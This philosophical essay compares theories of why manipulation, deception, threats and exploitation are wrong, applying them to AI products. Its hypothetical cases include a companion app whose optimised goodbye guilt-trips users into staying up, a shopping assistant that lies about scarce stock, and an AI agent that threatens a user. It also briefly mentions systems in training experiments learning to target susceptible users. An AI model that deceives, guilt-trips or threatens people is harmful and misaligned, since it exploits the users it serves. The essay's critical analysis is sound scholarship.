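In 1996, Noggle compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator moves away from their ideal settings. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may soon lose her job, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. What he says is true, but he draws her attention to it during a decision it has nothing to do with.

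This account works well for trickery but badly for nagging, which need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if people act akratically, or against their own better judgement. The parent believes they should refuse the phone but gives in anyway. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) develops this into the Mistake Account, on which all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces a choice that people themselves judge to be worse.

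The account also explains simply what is objectionable about the night-time feed. A user who thinks they should go to sleep but keeps scrolling is making a mistake by their own standards, and the feed holds their attention because they are prone to make it. This would be true even if the user were told exactly how the feed worked. Noggle's earlier paper had already counted temptation as manipulation, giving the example of Satan inviting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread.

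But not everyone who gives in to pressure acts akratically. After a month of nagging, a second parent might decide that buying a phone is worth it for some peace. This parent makes no obvious mistake, yet the teenager has done the same thing as the first parent's child. Noggle could consistently reply that the second teenager has only made refusing more unpleasant, which is not manipulation. But then, of two teenagers who nag in the same words with the same aim, one manipulates and the other doesn't, because their parents think differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cohen's doubts about whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

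The view also does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but the same mistake can occur without manipulation. A railway clerk might misread the timetable in good faith and cause a passenger to miss the last train. A malicious clerk could induce the same mistake with the same words, but only the malicious clerk would have manipulated the passenger.

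### Whose standards decide what is a mistake

Noggle's 1996 paper distinguishes the two clerks by judging influence against the influencer's own standards. Manipulators try to move people away from what the manipulators themselves consider ideal. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, since liars say what they believe to be false. With this standard, we also don't need to settle whether a situation really calls for anger or only for annoyance.

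Werner argues that this standard is too permissive. In one case, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group in order to frighten her, sincerely believing that fear is the right thing for her to feel. Werner also imagines Egon, who thinks that other people's beliefs and emotions are ideal when they serve him. Egon constantly lies and plays on people's feelings, but by this standard he never manipulates anyone, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal. An app optimised only for engagement would similarly not count as manipulative if we treated engagement as its view of what is best for users.

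The alternatives also have problems. An objective standard requires someone to decide how much guilt a situation deserves. The influencer may not know the target's own standards, and Noggle rejects using them because people could then never know whether they were manipulating someone.

### The wallet at gunpoint

A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint reasons well. They correctly believe that the robber has a gun, their fear is appropriate and draws their attention to what matters most, and they judge that their life is worth more than the wallet. The robber has hidden nothing from them. Klenk makes the same point about coercion in general, writing that a credible and efficient threat gives its victim a good reason to comply. The robbery is surely wrongful influence, so something other than bad reasoning by the victim must make it wrong.

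A defender of this view could reply that terror often impairs judgement. But the robber also wrongs a victim who stays calm, and that victim would still hand over the wallet after thinking it through.

A better reply is that the robber created the victim's reason to give him anything. But people often create reasons for one another, and an employer who offers a wage can give someone a reason to get up at six without wronging them. The robber differs because he creates the reason by threatening something he has no right to take. This explains the wrong by appeal to the victim's rights, not the quality of the victim's reasoning. Raz makes a similar distinction when he says that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options.

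One could also add pressure to the definition. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) discusses a definition of this kind from Kenton and colleagues. It says that an AI agent manipulates people when its communication gets a response that benefits the agent, and does so either by bypassing their deliberation, by giving them a faulty mental state, or by making them worse off if they do not comply. This covers the robbery and might be useful for testing a system, but it doesn't explain what a faulty mental state and a well-founded fear of being shot have in common.

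Perhaps the common feature is the influencer's attitude to other people's reasons. Klenk says that coercers, unlike persuaders, do not care for its own sake whether people act on an appreciation of their reasons. Manipulators don't either. This is the most promising way to bring threats into the reasoning view, but the truthful salesman also lacks this concern and does nothing wrong. The lack of concern is therefore common to many wrongs but isn't enough to make an act wrong.

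The Mistake Account also has trouble explaining why some threats are worse than others. A friend who threatens to sulk may get someone to give in against their better judgement. If the friend threatens to burn down that person's house, giving in is probably the right decision. The second threat is plainly more wrong even though giving in to it is no longer a mistake, so something other than a mistake must explain why it is worse.

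Someone could accept all this and limit the reasoning view to deception and manipulation. That would suit the aims of Noggle and Gorin, who were defining manipulation, not looking for what it shares with robbery. But the view would then not identify a single feature shared by all wrongful influence. It would not cover the threatening agent, because agreeing to the deal may be a sensible response to a real danger. It would also cover only some exploitation. The night-time feed depends on a lapse of judgement, but Locke's captain is right to think that an anchor is worth 5,000 pounds to a ship in distress.

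### Whether the wrong needs an intention

It is unclear whether the reasoning view applies to AI systems, which may have no intentions. Gorin's definition includes the word "deliberately", and Noggle's 2020 paper describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. However, Noggle's 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the Mistake Account in terms of influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This wording could apply to a system that was not attempting anything.

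Some human cases make a strict intention requirement look doubtful. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children sometimes manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. Baron proposes that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it.

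The *Encyclopedia* describes several views on whether an algorithm that tries out messages and keeps whatever works can manipulate people, ranging from those that require no state of mind to those that require a full intention. In between, Jessica Pepp and colleagues hold that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. Klenk proposes looking for a lack of concern about how the influence works, and a related proposal is to look for too little care by the designer.

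If no state of mind is required, the railway clerk's honest error is hard to exclude. But if intention is required, a company can avoid the charge by letting software discover the guilt trip for it. This worry is realistic, because some systems in training experiments have learned to target susceptible users. Appealing to a looser sense settles what to call the influence, but not whether anyone has wronged the user. Blaming careless designers deals with both problems, because the clerk took reasonable care and the company did not. The wrong then lies in what the designer failed to check rather than in what happens in the user's mind.

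*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger 2026) takes another approach to the related problem of deception by generalising the notion of attitudes such as belief and intention. Neither Klenk nor Tarsney requires an intention to mislead. Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method, while Tarsney looks only at the method's effect.

### Klenk's test of how the influence was chosen

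Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, where negligence means not caring whether one's method reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to recognise their reasons and act on them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion.

The main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. A persuader would have, but a manipulator would have kept the method as long as it worked. Klenk thinks this explains why people who sulk or nag can manipulate without planning to, since they do whatever gets them what they want. By the same test, a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where children will take it is a manipulator if the manager cares only that they take it.

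Klenk adds a second condition, that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons, and counts anyone who fails either condition as a manipulator. The addition is meant to handle the case of Mr Spock, whom people can influence only by written proofs. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him, but the second condition doesn't achieve this, because such proofs always reveal reasons and so satisfy it. The condition also seems to count a well-meaning teacher whose diagram confuses the class as a manipulator. The counterfactual test alone serves Klenk's central idea better.

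On that test, the health chatbot's vivid description of smoking is not manipulative if its developers chose it because it helps smokers appreciate the danger. The same accurate words are manipulative if the developers would have used any description that cut smoking rates, true or not. Klenk holds that some manipulation is permissible. It is wrong when it breaks a norm that requires persuasion in the context, and lovers or the parents of small children may often manipulate without breaking one. So carelessness identifies manipulation, but whether it is wrong depends largely on these norms, and Klenk says little about where they come from.

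### Tarsney's test of what people would endorse

Tarsney wants a standard for AI systems that is stricter than the one people apply to each other, and that people can apply without knowing a system's mental states. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it intends to persuade them.

Tarsney calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it "tends to move its addressee's beliefs" about the question further from those that "she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. She would endorse a belief or choice if, were she better informed, she would regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances.

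Conditions are semi-ideal when a person has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and enough time to think for a question of that difficulty. Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. The conditions are modest so that researchers could roughly create them. Researchers could then compare what people believe or choose before hearing from the AI system, what they believe or choose afterwards, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

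For a yes-or-no question, the definition of deception can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that someone first gives to "yes", *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and *r* the probability she gives after hearing the statement. The statement moves her in the wrong direction if |*r* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|. For questions with more possible answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

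The health chatbot can deceive someone without manipulating her. To use invented numbers, suppose a smoker thinks there is a 20% chance that smoking will kill her, and would say 50% under semi-ideal conditions. A vivid but accurate description raises her estimate to 90%. Her estimate was 30 points from the semi-ideal one and is now 40 points from it, so a description that tends to have this effect is deceptive about the risk. If it also leads her to quit, and she would endorse quitting under semi-ideal conditions, it is not manipulative.

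Tarsney measures people against their own informed views to avoid permitting paternalism. If the standard were what the evidence supports, a system might be allowed to conceal evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. But the definition of manipulation still permits some paternalism. When Irving uses a guilt trip to keep Tonya from returning to an abusive partner, he moves her towards a choice she would probably endorse. On Tarsney's test this is not manipulative, although many people think Irving should have helped her honestly.

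The definition of deception also misclassifies some statements about private facts. The number of items in a retailer's warehouse, for example, is not normally available to humanity. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an item is about to sell out, and would still think so after reading everything public. If a warning from the shopping assistant raises her estimate to 80%, it moves her equally far from her semi-ideal belief whether the warning is true or false. The obvious repair is to base the semi-ideal belief also on relevant information that the speaker or its operator holds, so that only the false warning counts as deceptive.

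The choice of baseline also matters for threats. Without the agent's threat, the person would refuse the deal and, on reflection, prefer to refuse it. Once the agent has made the threat, they might on reflection prefer to agree. Tarsney's test is based on what they would endorse in their "actual circumstances", so the verdict depends on whether those circumstances include the threat.

### The guilt-inducing goodbye

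Suppose a user of the companion app says goodnight at midnight. The app replies that it will be lonely and asks whether they really have to go, and the user stays for another hour. The developer's software had tried many replies to goodbyes and kept the one after which users stayed longest.

On Noggle's account, whether the farewell manipulated the user depends on what went on in their mind. They may have felt guilty about abandoning someone who would suffer. If the app cannot suffer, that guilt is misplaced and the farewell worked by trickery. Or they may have known they owed the app nothing and thought they ought to sleep, but stayed because leaving felt awkward, in which case the farewell worked by pressure. If they decided that another hour of conversation was worth being tired for, they made no mistake, and the farewell did not manipulate them.

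Klenk's test can be applied without asking the user. The farewell is manipulative in all three versions of the story because the developer's software would have kept it whether or not it revealed a reason to stay, and nothing in the process would have led the developer to replace it. Whether it is wrong depends on the norms for talking to a companion app, which are unsettled. Klenk (2025) treats "as-if social relationships with machines" as one of the ethical questions that arise specifically from generative AI. Lovers may coax each other to stay, and a company selling artificial romance might claim that it may do the same. One reason to reject that claim is that a lover usually wants to be with the other person, while the company wants the user to spend time in the app.

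Tarsney's test here is whether farewells like this tend to keep users up when they would have preferred to log off if informed and given time to think. For someone with work in the morning, they probably do. The test for deception is separate, so a user who never believed the app was lonely may lose an hour's sleep to the farewell without being deceived.

The accounts disagree most clearly about a user who stays out of misplaced guilt and is later glad of it. Perhaps the conversation helped them through a bad night, and they would endorse having stayed even after learning how the developer chose the farewell. The farewell is not manipulative by Tarsney's test if it tends to affect this user that way. It is manipulative on Noggle's account, because the guilt was a mistake even though staying helped the user, and on Klenk's, because the developer's method was careless.

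The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a more careful developer rejects every farewell that plays on guilt but keeps one that mentions a breathing exercise the user had asked to finish before bed. This farewell passes Klenk's counterfactual test because it reveals a real reason to stay, and the developer would have dropped it if it didn't. By Tarsney's test, it is manipulative if it tends to lead to an hour of chat that the user would not endorse. By Noggle's, the answer again depends on whether the user stayed because of a mistake. A reviewer with only the developer's records could apply Klenk's test to this farewell, but would need evidence from users to apply the other two.

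## The views that the common wrong is harm or unchecked power

The companion app's user loses an hour's sleep whichever account of manipulation is right. On the harm view, the farewell is wrong because of that loss, and lies, guilt trips and threats are different ways of leaving people worse off. On the power view, the wrong is that the company can keep the user up when it likes and the user has no say in how it uses that ability. Neither view depends on how well the victim reasons, so both might explain why the robbery at gunpoint is wrong, which the reasoning view could not.

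### Who knows most about a person's life

Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives the most developed version of the harm view, a welfarist argument that manipulation lets outsiders who know less make people's choices for them. The shopping assistant's customer knows whether she needs a coat, what else she could do with the money and how much debt would worry her. The retailer knows almost none of this. If a false warning about stock persuades her to buy, her decision is based on the retailer's wish to sell when it should have been based on what she knows. She may still love the coat, but if outsiders settle many decisions in this way, more of them will turn out badly.

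Sunstein's earlier article *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) traces the objection to a version of John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which holds that people know what is in their best interests and should be free to decide accordingly. It adds that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare rather than the chooser's. These are separate worries, since an outsider may know too little about someone's life to judge what is good for them, or may be pursuing their own interests.

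The worry about ignorance is weaker when the outsider is a company whose feed has years of data on its users. Klenk (2022) notes in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that recommender systems, the software that chooses what a feed shows, can reliably infer people's beliefs and dispositions from how they use it. Sunstein has also softened his wording. In 2022 he wrote that outsiders "lack critical information", while in *Evaluating Manipulation* they are only likely to lack it. But data that predict what will keep someone scrolling may not show whether scrolling is good for them. Even if the company knew both, it might still prefer to keep them scrolling. The argument against a well-informed company therefore depends mostly on what the company wants.

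### Manipulation as theft

Sunstein also claims that some manipulation is a form of theft. His examples in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. If a free trial turns into a $10-a-month subscription, the terms are hard to find, and a customer notices after six months, she has lost $60 even though nobody told her anything false. The free trial meets both conditions that an article in The Guardian uses to identify the worst cases: people do not clearly know that they are committing themselves, and they would refuse if they had full knowledge.

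The comparison with theft explains why a law against fraud might not be enough, since the worst manipulation may not count as fraud or deception. But it supports the harm view less than it seems to. If a thief steals $60 that a gambler would have lost at the tables that night, the gambler is no worse off, yet the thief has still robbed him because the money was his. Calling manipulation theft therefore assumes an account of what belongs to people, which the harm view does not supply.

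The account of manipulation as theft is easier to apply to money than to time. The companion app takes an hour of its user's night, but so does a friend who will not get off the phone. Whether either has stolen the hour depends on whether the other person gave it freely, and we cannot tell that from the lost sleep. Sunstein claims only that some cases of manipulation are theft.

### Manipulation that benefits its target

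If Irving's guilt trip keeps Tonya away from an abusive partner, she is better off, and on a simple harm view he did nothing wrong. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Moti Gorin describes a vulnerable patient who can respond to good reasons. Someone turns her medication schedule into a game so that she takes her pills on time. Gorin thinks this is permissible but still pro tanto wrong. If harm were the only objection to manipulation, the benefit to the patient would have nothing to outweigh.

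One reply is to deny that such cases are manipulation. Anne Barnhill, whose account Gorin discusses, defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically aren't, or in the circumstances probably aren't, in their self-interest. On this definition Irving may not have manipulated Tonya, but she could still object to what he did.

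The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, asks instead for a clearer distinction between good and bad manipulation. Baron holds that good reflection is open-minded and serves people's own goals, and that manipulation is bad because it is designed to prevent such reflection or the choice that would result from it. Irving does not prevent the choice, but he may have meant to prevent the reflection, and if so, Baron can criticise him. A welfarist then has to explain why preventing reflection was bad when it would have changed nothing.

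The natural explanation is that reflection usually helps. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* treats the norm against manipulation, on welfarist grounds, as a rule of thumb. People who think they are manipulating someone for that person's own good are often mistaken, so a general rule against it may do more good than case-by-case judgement. This is a sensible reason to have the rule, but it does not give Tonya a complaint, because the harm that justifies the rule happens to other people on other occasions.

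A harm theorist could also count the insult as a harm. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, allows that dignity might be part of welfare or an independent value. If it is part of welfare, Irving left Tonya worse off in one respect even though he helped her in others. This gives the right verdict, but only because we already think guilt trips are an affront to dignity, so the harm can't explain why they are.

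Klenk's variation on *Othello* makes the difficulty clearer. In the play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk supposes that she really is. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it.

### A feature that helps most users and harms some

In the cases so far, the harm and the benefit have fallen on the same person, but companies more often make choices that help some users and harm others. Suppose an app adds late-night notifications. They make 900,000 users slightly better off, by 1 unit of wellbeing each, but another 100,000 users are vulnerable to compulsive use and lose 5 units each. If we simply add up the gains (900,000) and losses (500,000), the feature is acceptable because the total is +400,000.

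The total would rise to +900,000 if the company switched off the notifications for only the vulnerable users. A company whose software has already learned who scrolls when lonely could probably do this, so even someone who holds the simplest harm view can criticise it for leaving those users' notifications on. The example is harder when the company can't tell the two groups apart and must give the feature to everyone or to no one.

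The 100,000 still seem to have a complaint, because each of them loses five times as much as anyone else gains. A harm theorist might recognise this by giving extra weight to the worst off, an approach called prioritarianism. If the vulnerable users are badly off and their losses count double, the losses come to 1,000,000 and the total is −100,000. Any weight above 1.8 is enough to reject the feature.

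But if only 10,000 of the million users are vulnerable, the other 990,000 gain 990,000 units, the vulnerable lose 50,000, and the total is negative only if the weight exceeds 19.8. Each vulnerable user loses as much as before and by the same means, so it would be odd if their complaints disappeared because more people enjoyed the notifications. People who can't stop scrolling also aren't always badly off. Someone with a good job and a happy family may lose 5 units too, and extra weight for the worst off would not make that loss count for more.

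The best form of the harm view doesn't use the total to decide who has a complaint, so many small benefits to others can't cancel one person's complaint. Each person who loses 5 units has a pro tanto complaint, and the gains to others affect only whether the company may go ahead anyway. If it may, it might still owe those users a warning, an off switch or compensation.

It still does not explain what is wrong with the *influence*. Suppose the company stops supporting old phones. The app gets faster for 900,000 people, who gain 1 unit each, and 100,000 owners of old phones lose 5 units each. The numbers are the same, and the phone owners may deserve some help. But nobody has deceived them, manipulated their emotions or profited from a compulsion. The vulnerable users have an objection that the phone owners lack, and the size of the loss can't explain the difference.

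### Power that its subjects do not control

On the power view, influence can be wrong without causing any loss. The view comes from republicanism, a tradition in political theory with Roman roots. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans think that freedom is the absence of domination. As Marianna Capasso explains in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time.

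Interference can also occur without domination. If a user sets an app to lock at midnight, the app interferes with their scrolling, but they can change the setting. Pettit used to draw this distinction by asking whether a power is "arbitrary", meaning that nothing forces its holder to follow the interests and ideas of the people subject to it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* applies this to people who make a living from online content, arguing that even those whom the algorithm rewards are not free if everything depends on a power that owes nobody an explanation.

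On this view, lies, threats and dependence all give one party power over another's choices that the other can't control. The AI agent's threat takes away the option of refusing the deal and keeping the messages private. The shopping assistant's lie leaves the options unchanged but misrepresents them. Someone who depends on a companion app for company may face neither a threat nor a lie, but the app's owner can change the terms of the relationship overnight.

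On Capasso's account, manipulation is a kind of interference, and it amounts to domination only if its targets cannot check it. She doesn't think disclosure is enough to give them that check, since people can know exactly what a company is doing and still have no way to contest it.

### Exploitation as domination

Exploitation with consent is a problem for the agency, reasoning and harm views, because Locke's captain decides for himself, reasons well and is better off with the anchor. The power view explains the wrong more directly, since the merchant uses his hold over the captain to enrich himself.

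Vrousalis (2013) develops this answer in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*. He imagines people stuck in a deep pit with mudslides, who are vulnerable because of where they are. If someone above them has a rope, they are also vulnerable to that person, who can decide whether to throw it. On Vrousalis's definition, exploiters use this second kind of vulnerability to extract a net benefit. The captain is vulnerable to the storm in any case, but he is vulnerable to the merchant because the merchant has the anchor.

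In a second example, a passer-by could easily rescue someone from a pit but will only do it for a million euros or the person's signature on a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation if anything is. He adds that the victim may have had a fair start in life and turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits, so the wrong need not come from an earlier injustice. But his definition requires a "systematic relationship", and it is not obvious that the two strangers have one.

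Exploitation does not have to be intentional either. Vrousalis describes a hungry man who must sell his expensive coat to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire, offers very little and exploits him without knowing it. A company might also exploit its lonely users unknowingly if its software had identified them without alerting anyone.

Whether the night-time feed exploits its users may depend on which of Vrousalis's works one follows. The general definition from 2013 covers any net benefit from someone's vulnerability, which would include advertising revenue. *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019) holds that the wrong is one-sided service to others, which necessarily takes the form of labour time or effort. Scrolling takes time but is hard to see as labour. If it isn't labour, the feed's operator may profit from its users' loneliness without exploiting them in the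 2019 sense.

Vrousalis and Pettit also mean different things by domination. Vrousalis objects that domination can increase people's options, as the rescuer's offer does, and so need not make them less free. He also thinks that Pettit does not settle which interests a power must follow. For Vrousalis, people dominate others when they disrespectfully take advantage of their power over them.

### One company and many users

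The power view fits cases in which a company influences many people slightly. Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users' feeds showed, as Sunstein puts it, that the company had power over their emotions. A few gloomier posts in a week may do one person very little harm, but a republican can object that the company could do this to all its users without having to ask them.

Gorin likewise stresses scale. A small group of designers can now influence billions of people through devices they carry everywhere. Although he does not think online manipulation differs in kind from offline manipulation, he thinks we have good reason to treat them differently, as we do nuclear weapons and hand grenades. Political influence at this scale raises a further objection. According to *Manipulation in Politics*, manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends, and it can do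 so without a measurable loss to any individual voter.

A company might defend itself by saying that users can always leave, but the freedom to leave any one feed is not much protection if all the others work in the same way. An example that Vrousalis uses to discuss employers and workers helps show why. Three thugs could overpower a man together, but each is too weak to do it alone. One of them threatens him, takes his money and runs off without sharing it. That thug dominates the man, even though his power depends on the other two.

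Capasso's remedy is a "net of protection" that would let users contest what companies do, possibly with a public body to oversee them. She prefers contestation to consent as a basis for legitimacy. On this view, the companion app's users would need some way to make its owner stop, and the owner could not answer the objection merely by announcing that it had tested its farewells.

### An adviser who uses only good arguments

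Suppose millions of people consult an AI adviser that is extremely persuasive but uses only sound arguments. If power means the ability to change what people do, the adviser has a great deal of it, so the power view seems to imply that its good advice is impermissible.

Pettit's definition is narrower, since it concerns the power to *interfere*, and a sound argument neither removes people's options nor misrepresents them. But the example of the kind master suggests that giving sound arguments isn't enough to rule out domination. The adviser's owner could replace them with misleading ones at any time. If nobody could detect or prevent the change, the owner would dominate the people who rely on the adviser, however good its advice has been.

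This is a reasonable thing to say about the owner's position but not about the advice, because nobody who follows a sound argument to a sensible decision has been wronged. Similarly, a smoker might rightly want an independent check on the company that runs the health chatbot and still have no complaint about the chatbot's accurate description of lung disease.

The unchecked-power view does not have to condemn every inequality. Pettit (2006) argues that republicanism supports important constraints on property and exchange without being hostile to commerce. A shopper who can go elsewhere and take a dispute to court is not at the shopkeeper's mercy. Independent audits, second opinions and an easy way to leave might similarly protect people who use an AI adviser.

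Vrousalis would clear the adviser on different grounds. Parents have power over their children, and lovers over each other, without dominating them, so he holds that domination also requires disrespect. His test of respect is roughly whether people could give their reasons for acting in an open conversation without having cause for shame or guilt. The adviser's owner could pass by telling a user that it gave them the information because it was true and they wanted to know. The feed's operator would fail, because it would have to admit showing a user more posts at one in the morning because they were lonely and couldn't stop.

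This is a good test, but it doesn't need to mention power, since a penniless stranger who lies to a millionaire would fail it too. Vrousalis (2016) criticises the philosopher Richard Arneson's account of exploitation for making exploitation depend entirely on unfairness. One could similarly criticise an account of wrongful influence that relied on disrespect to separate harmless uses of power from the rest.

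### A bad relationship or a wrongful act

Domination in Pettit's sense is a relationship that can last for years without anyone doing anything, whereas lies and threats are acts. Jonah Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of domination without interference do involve interference. If he is right, a critic could object to what the master does without needing a separate objection to the master's power. But the power view would then lose its main advantage, which is that it can criticise a company before the company has done anything to its users.

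Gorin tries to keep both by distinguishing relational domination, which requires no interaction, from interactive domination, which requires it. Influence is interactive domination if no effective rules or procedures force the influencer to track the target's reasons. Gorin concludes that all manipulation is domination in this sense. However, he deliberately leaves the word "power" out of this definition, and the result is close to his earlier account of manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons. The definition is a version of the reasoning view with a requirement for safeguards. Gorin also says it is not obvious to him that manipulation is wrong because it undermines freedom.

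Safeguards also do not remove the wrong in every case. Suppose the shopping assistant belongs to a small retailer in a country with strict consumer law. Customers can return anything within a month and easily switch to rival shops, and a regulator fines retailers who invent shortages. This retailer's power over its customers is about as well checked as a shop's can be. If the assistant tells a customer that stock is nearly gone when the warehouse is full, it still wrongs her by lying, even though she can get her money back and report the shop.

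## The view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes another right

The small retailer's customer had a right not to be lied to by the shop, and a refund does not change that. Gibert explains all wrongful manipulation in a similar way. On her Reductive View, manipulation is not wrong in itself. When manipulation wrongs someone, it does so by infringing another of their rights, and manipulation that infringes no other right is innocent.

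If this view is right, critics of AI systems need only ask whether the companion app's user had a right against its farewell, not whether the farewell counts as manipulation. Gibert proposes the view only for manipulation, but lies, threats and exploitation might also be wrong because they infringe rights.

### Gibert's argument

Gibert observes that most philosophers explain wrongful manipulation in non-moral terms, pointing to a feature they can describe without mentioning any other wrong. She argues against the reasoning view, which she divides into two versions. One says that manipulation is wrong because it influences people non-rationally, and the other says that it is wrong because it makes their reasoning worse.

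She rejects the non-rational version because it condemns too much innocent influence, such as hiring attractive staff to increase sales. According to Parmer, she argues against the other version with examples in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without doing much harm or infringing any right we already recognise. A saleswoman shows a man the suits before the sweaters and ties because their high prices will make him willing to pay more for the rest. A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe so that he will make risky, bad plays. A negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender.

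Gibert's intuition is that these four people do nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. If she is right, making someone reason worse is not a wrong-making feature, since all four do it.

Gibert compares two ways of unsettling a man in a business negotiation. She thinks it is permissible to play on his ego, but not to dredge up sensitive information so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well. Even if the two tactics cloud his judgement equally, the second seems worse, and the obvious explanation is that it violates his privacy. Gibert concludes that manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving them additional reasons, in a way that infringes their rights against interference. In an extract on the website Soziopolis, she accepts that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but says they forbid interference whether or not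 it stops anyone from acting autonomously.

The comparison shows that invading someone's privacy adds a wrong, but playing on the man's ego might already have been a smaller wrong. Gibert's conclusion therefore also depends on the intuition that the flatterer does nothing wrong.

### Whether the innocent cases are innocent

Parmer doubts that intuition, because Gibert takes most of her examples from areas of life where people already argue about manipulation. Some writers on negotiation hold that the parties should look for an agreement that suits everyone, without bluffing or misleading each other. American judges can exclude even relevant evidence if there is a serious risk of it misleading the jury, and the American Bar Association requires lawyers to be candid in court. Referees can penalise rugby players for faking an injury, and people often criticise athletes for trash talk.

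These disputes are a good reason not to treat Gibert's intuitions as settled. But many of the rules Parmer cites forbid deception, and Gibert can condemn a faked injury without condemning a taunt by saying that referees have a right not to be deceived. The criticism of trash talk is more relevant. A spectator who thinks less of the basketball player for taunting her opponent, though she told no lies, seems to object to how she got him to play badly. It is hard to say whether this is a moral objection or a complaint about style, and Parmer admits that the details are difficult to sort out.

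Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology or compensation for manipulating him, which suggests that nobody wronged him even slightly. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. He has forfeited his right to go free, and he may have forfeited a right against manipulation too. Gibert asks why he should lose a right concerning his reasoning in particular by taking hostages, and not just a right to carry out his plans. But one could ask the same about his arrest, which does much more than thwart his plans. Parmer's reply seems right, so the example does not support Gibert's argument.

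### How competition might excuse manipulation

Parmer argues that even if the lawyer and the basketball player act permissibly, the conventions of competition can explain why. People who join certain contests give up their complaint against manipulation, as boxers give up their complaint against punches. These conventions often serve a common good. For example, some defenders of the American legal system argue that if lawyers had to disclose evidence that damaged their own case, they would investigate less and trials would rest on less evidence. Parmer does not endorse this argument, but thinks arguments like it help explain why people accept such conventions.

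Gibert objects that if the man in the negotiation had given up his right not to be made to reason worse, the other side could use any tactic that had this effect, including shaming him. To avoid this result, one would have to say that he gave up the right only for tactics that infringe none of his other rights, and it would be a mystery why his permission had exactly those limits. Parmer finds such limits unmysterious, because someone who lets a visitor into their house has not allowed the visitor to break down the door. The owner can complain about the damage but not about trespass, and the man can likewise complain about the violation of his privacy but not about manipulation. Parmer concedes that we may still need to explain why joining a negotiation gives up one right and not another, but expects the details of each activity to explain this, as they explain why boxers may knock each other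 out and chess players may not.

This reply fits the saleswoman less well. Parmer would treat sales like business negotiation, but a man looking for a tie has not obviously entered a contest with the shop. One could say that shoppers know how shops arrange their goods, or that she wrongs him too slightly for anyone to notice. If neither answer is convincing, hers is Gibert's best example. AI companies would have similar trouble appealing to competitive conventions, since someone who opens a companion app for comfort is not competing with it.

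### Why people complain of manipulation

Parmer argues that if the Reductive View is true, the complaint "you manipulated me" either amounts to another complaint, such as "you invaded my privacy", or fails. People often make this complaint, so Gibert needs to explain why so many of them misdescribe other wrongs as manipulation. Parmer thinks Gibert can explain these mistakes only case by case, because she offers no general theory of rights against interference.

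Gibert may not need to say that people who complain of being manipulated are mistaken. "He touched me" can be a serious complaint, although much touching is innocent and the wrong lies in infringing someone's right over their body. "She manipulated me" might likewise describe what happened and leave the infringed right unstated. But people who complain of being touched can usually say which right they mean. Someone who cancelled a holiday because a friend sulked for a week may be sure that the friend treated them badly, but unable to name any right the friend infringed except a right against manipulation.

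### Molly, Sue and Tom

Gibert considers an example in which the only right at stake seems at first to be a right against manipulation. Molly and Sue both want to date Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert introduces the right just when her view needs it. Parmer also doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

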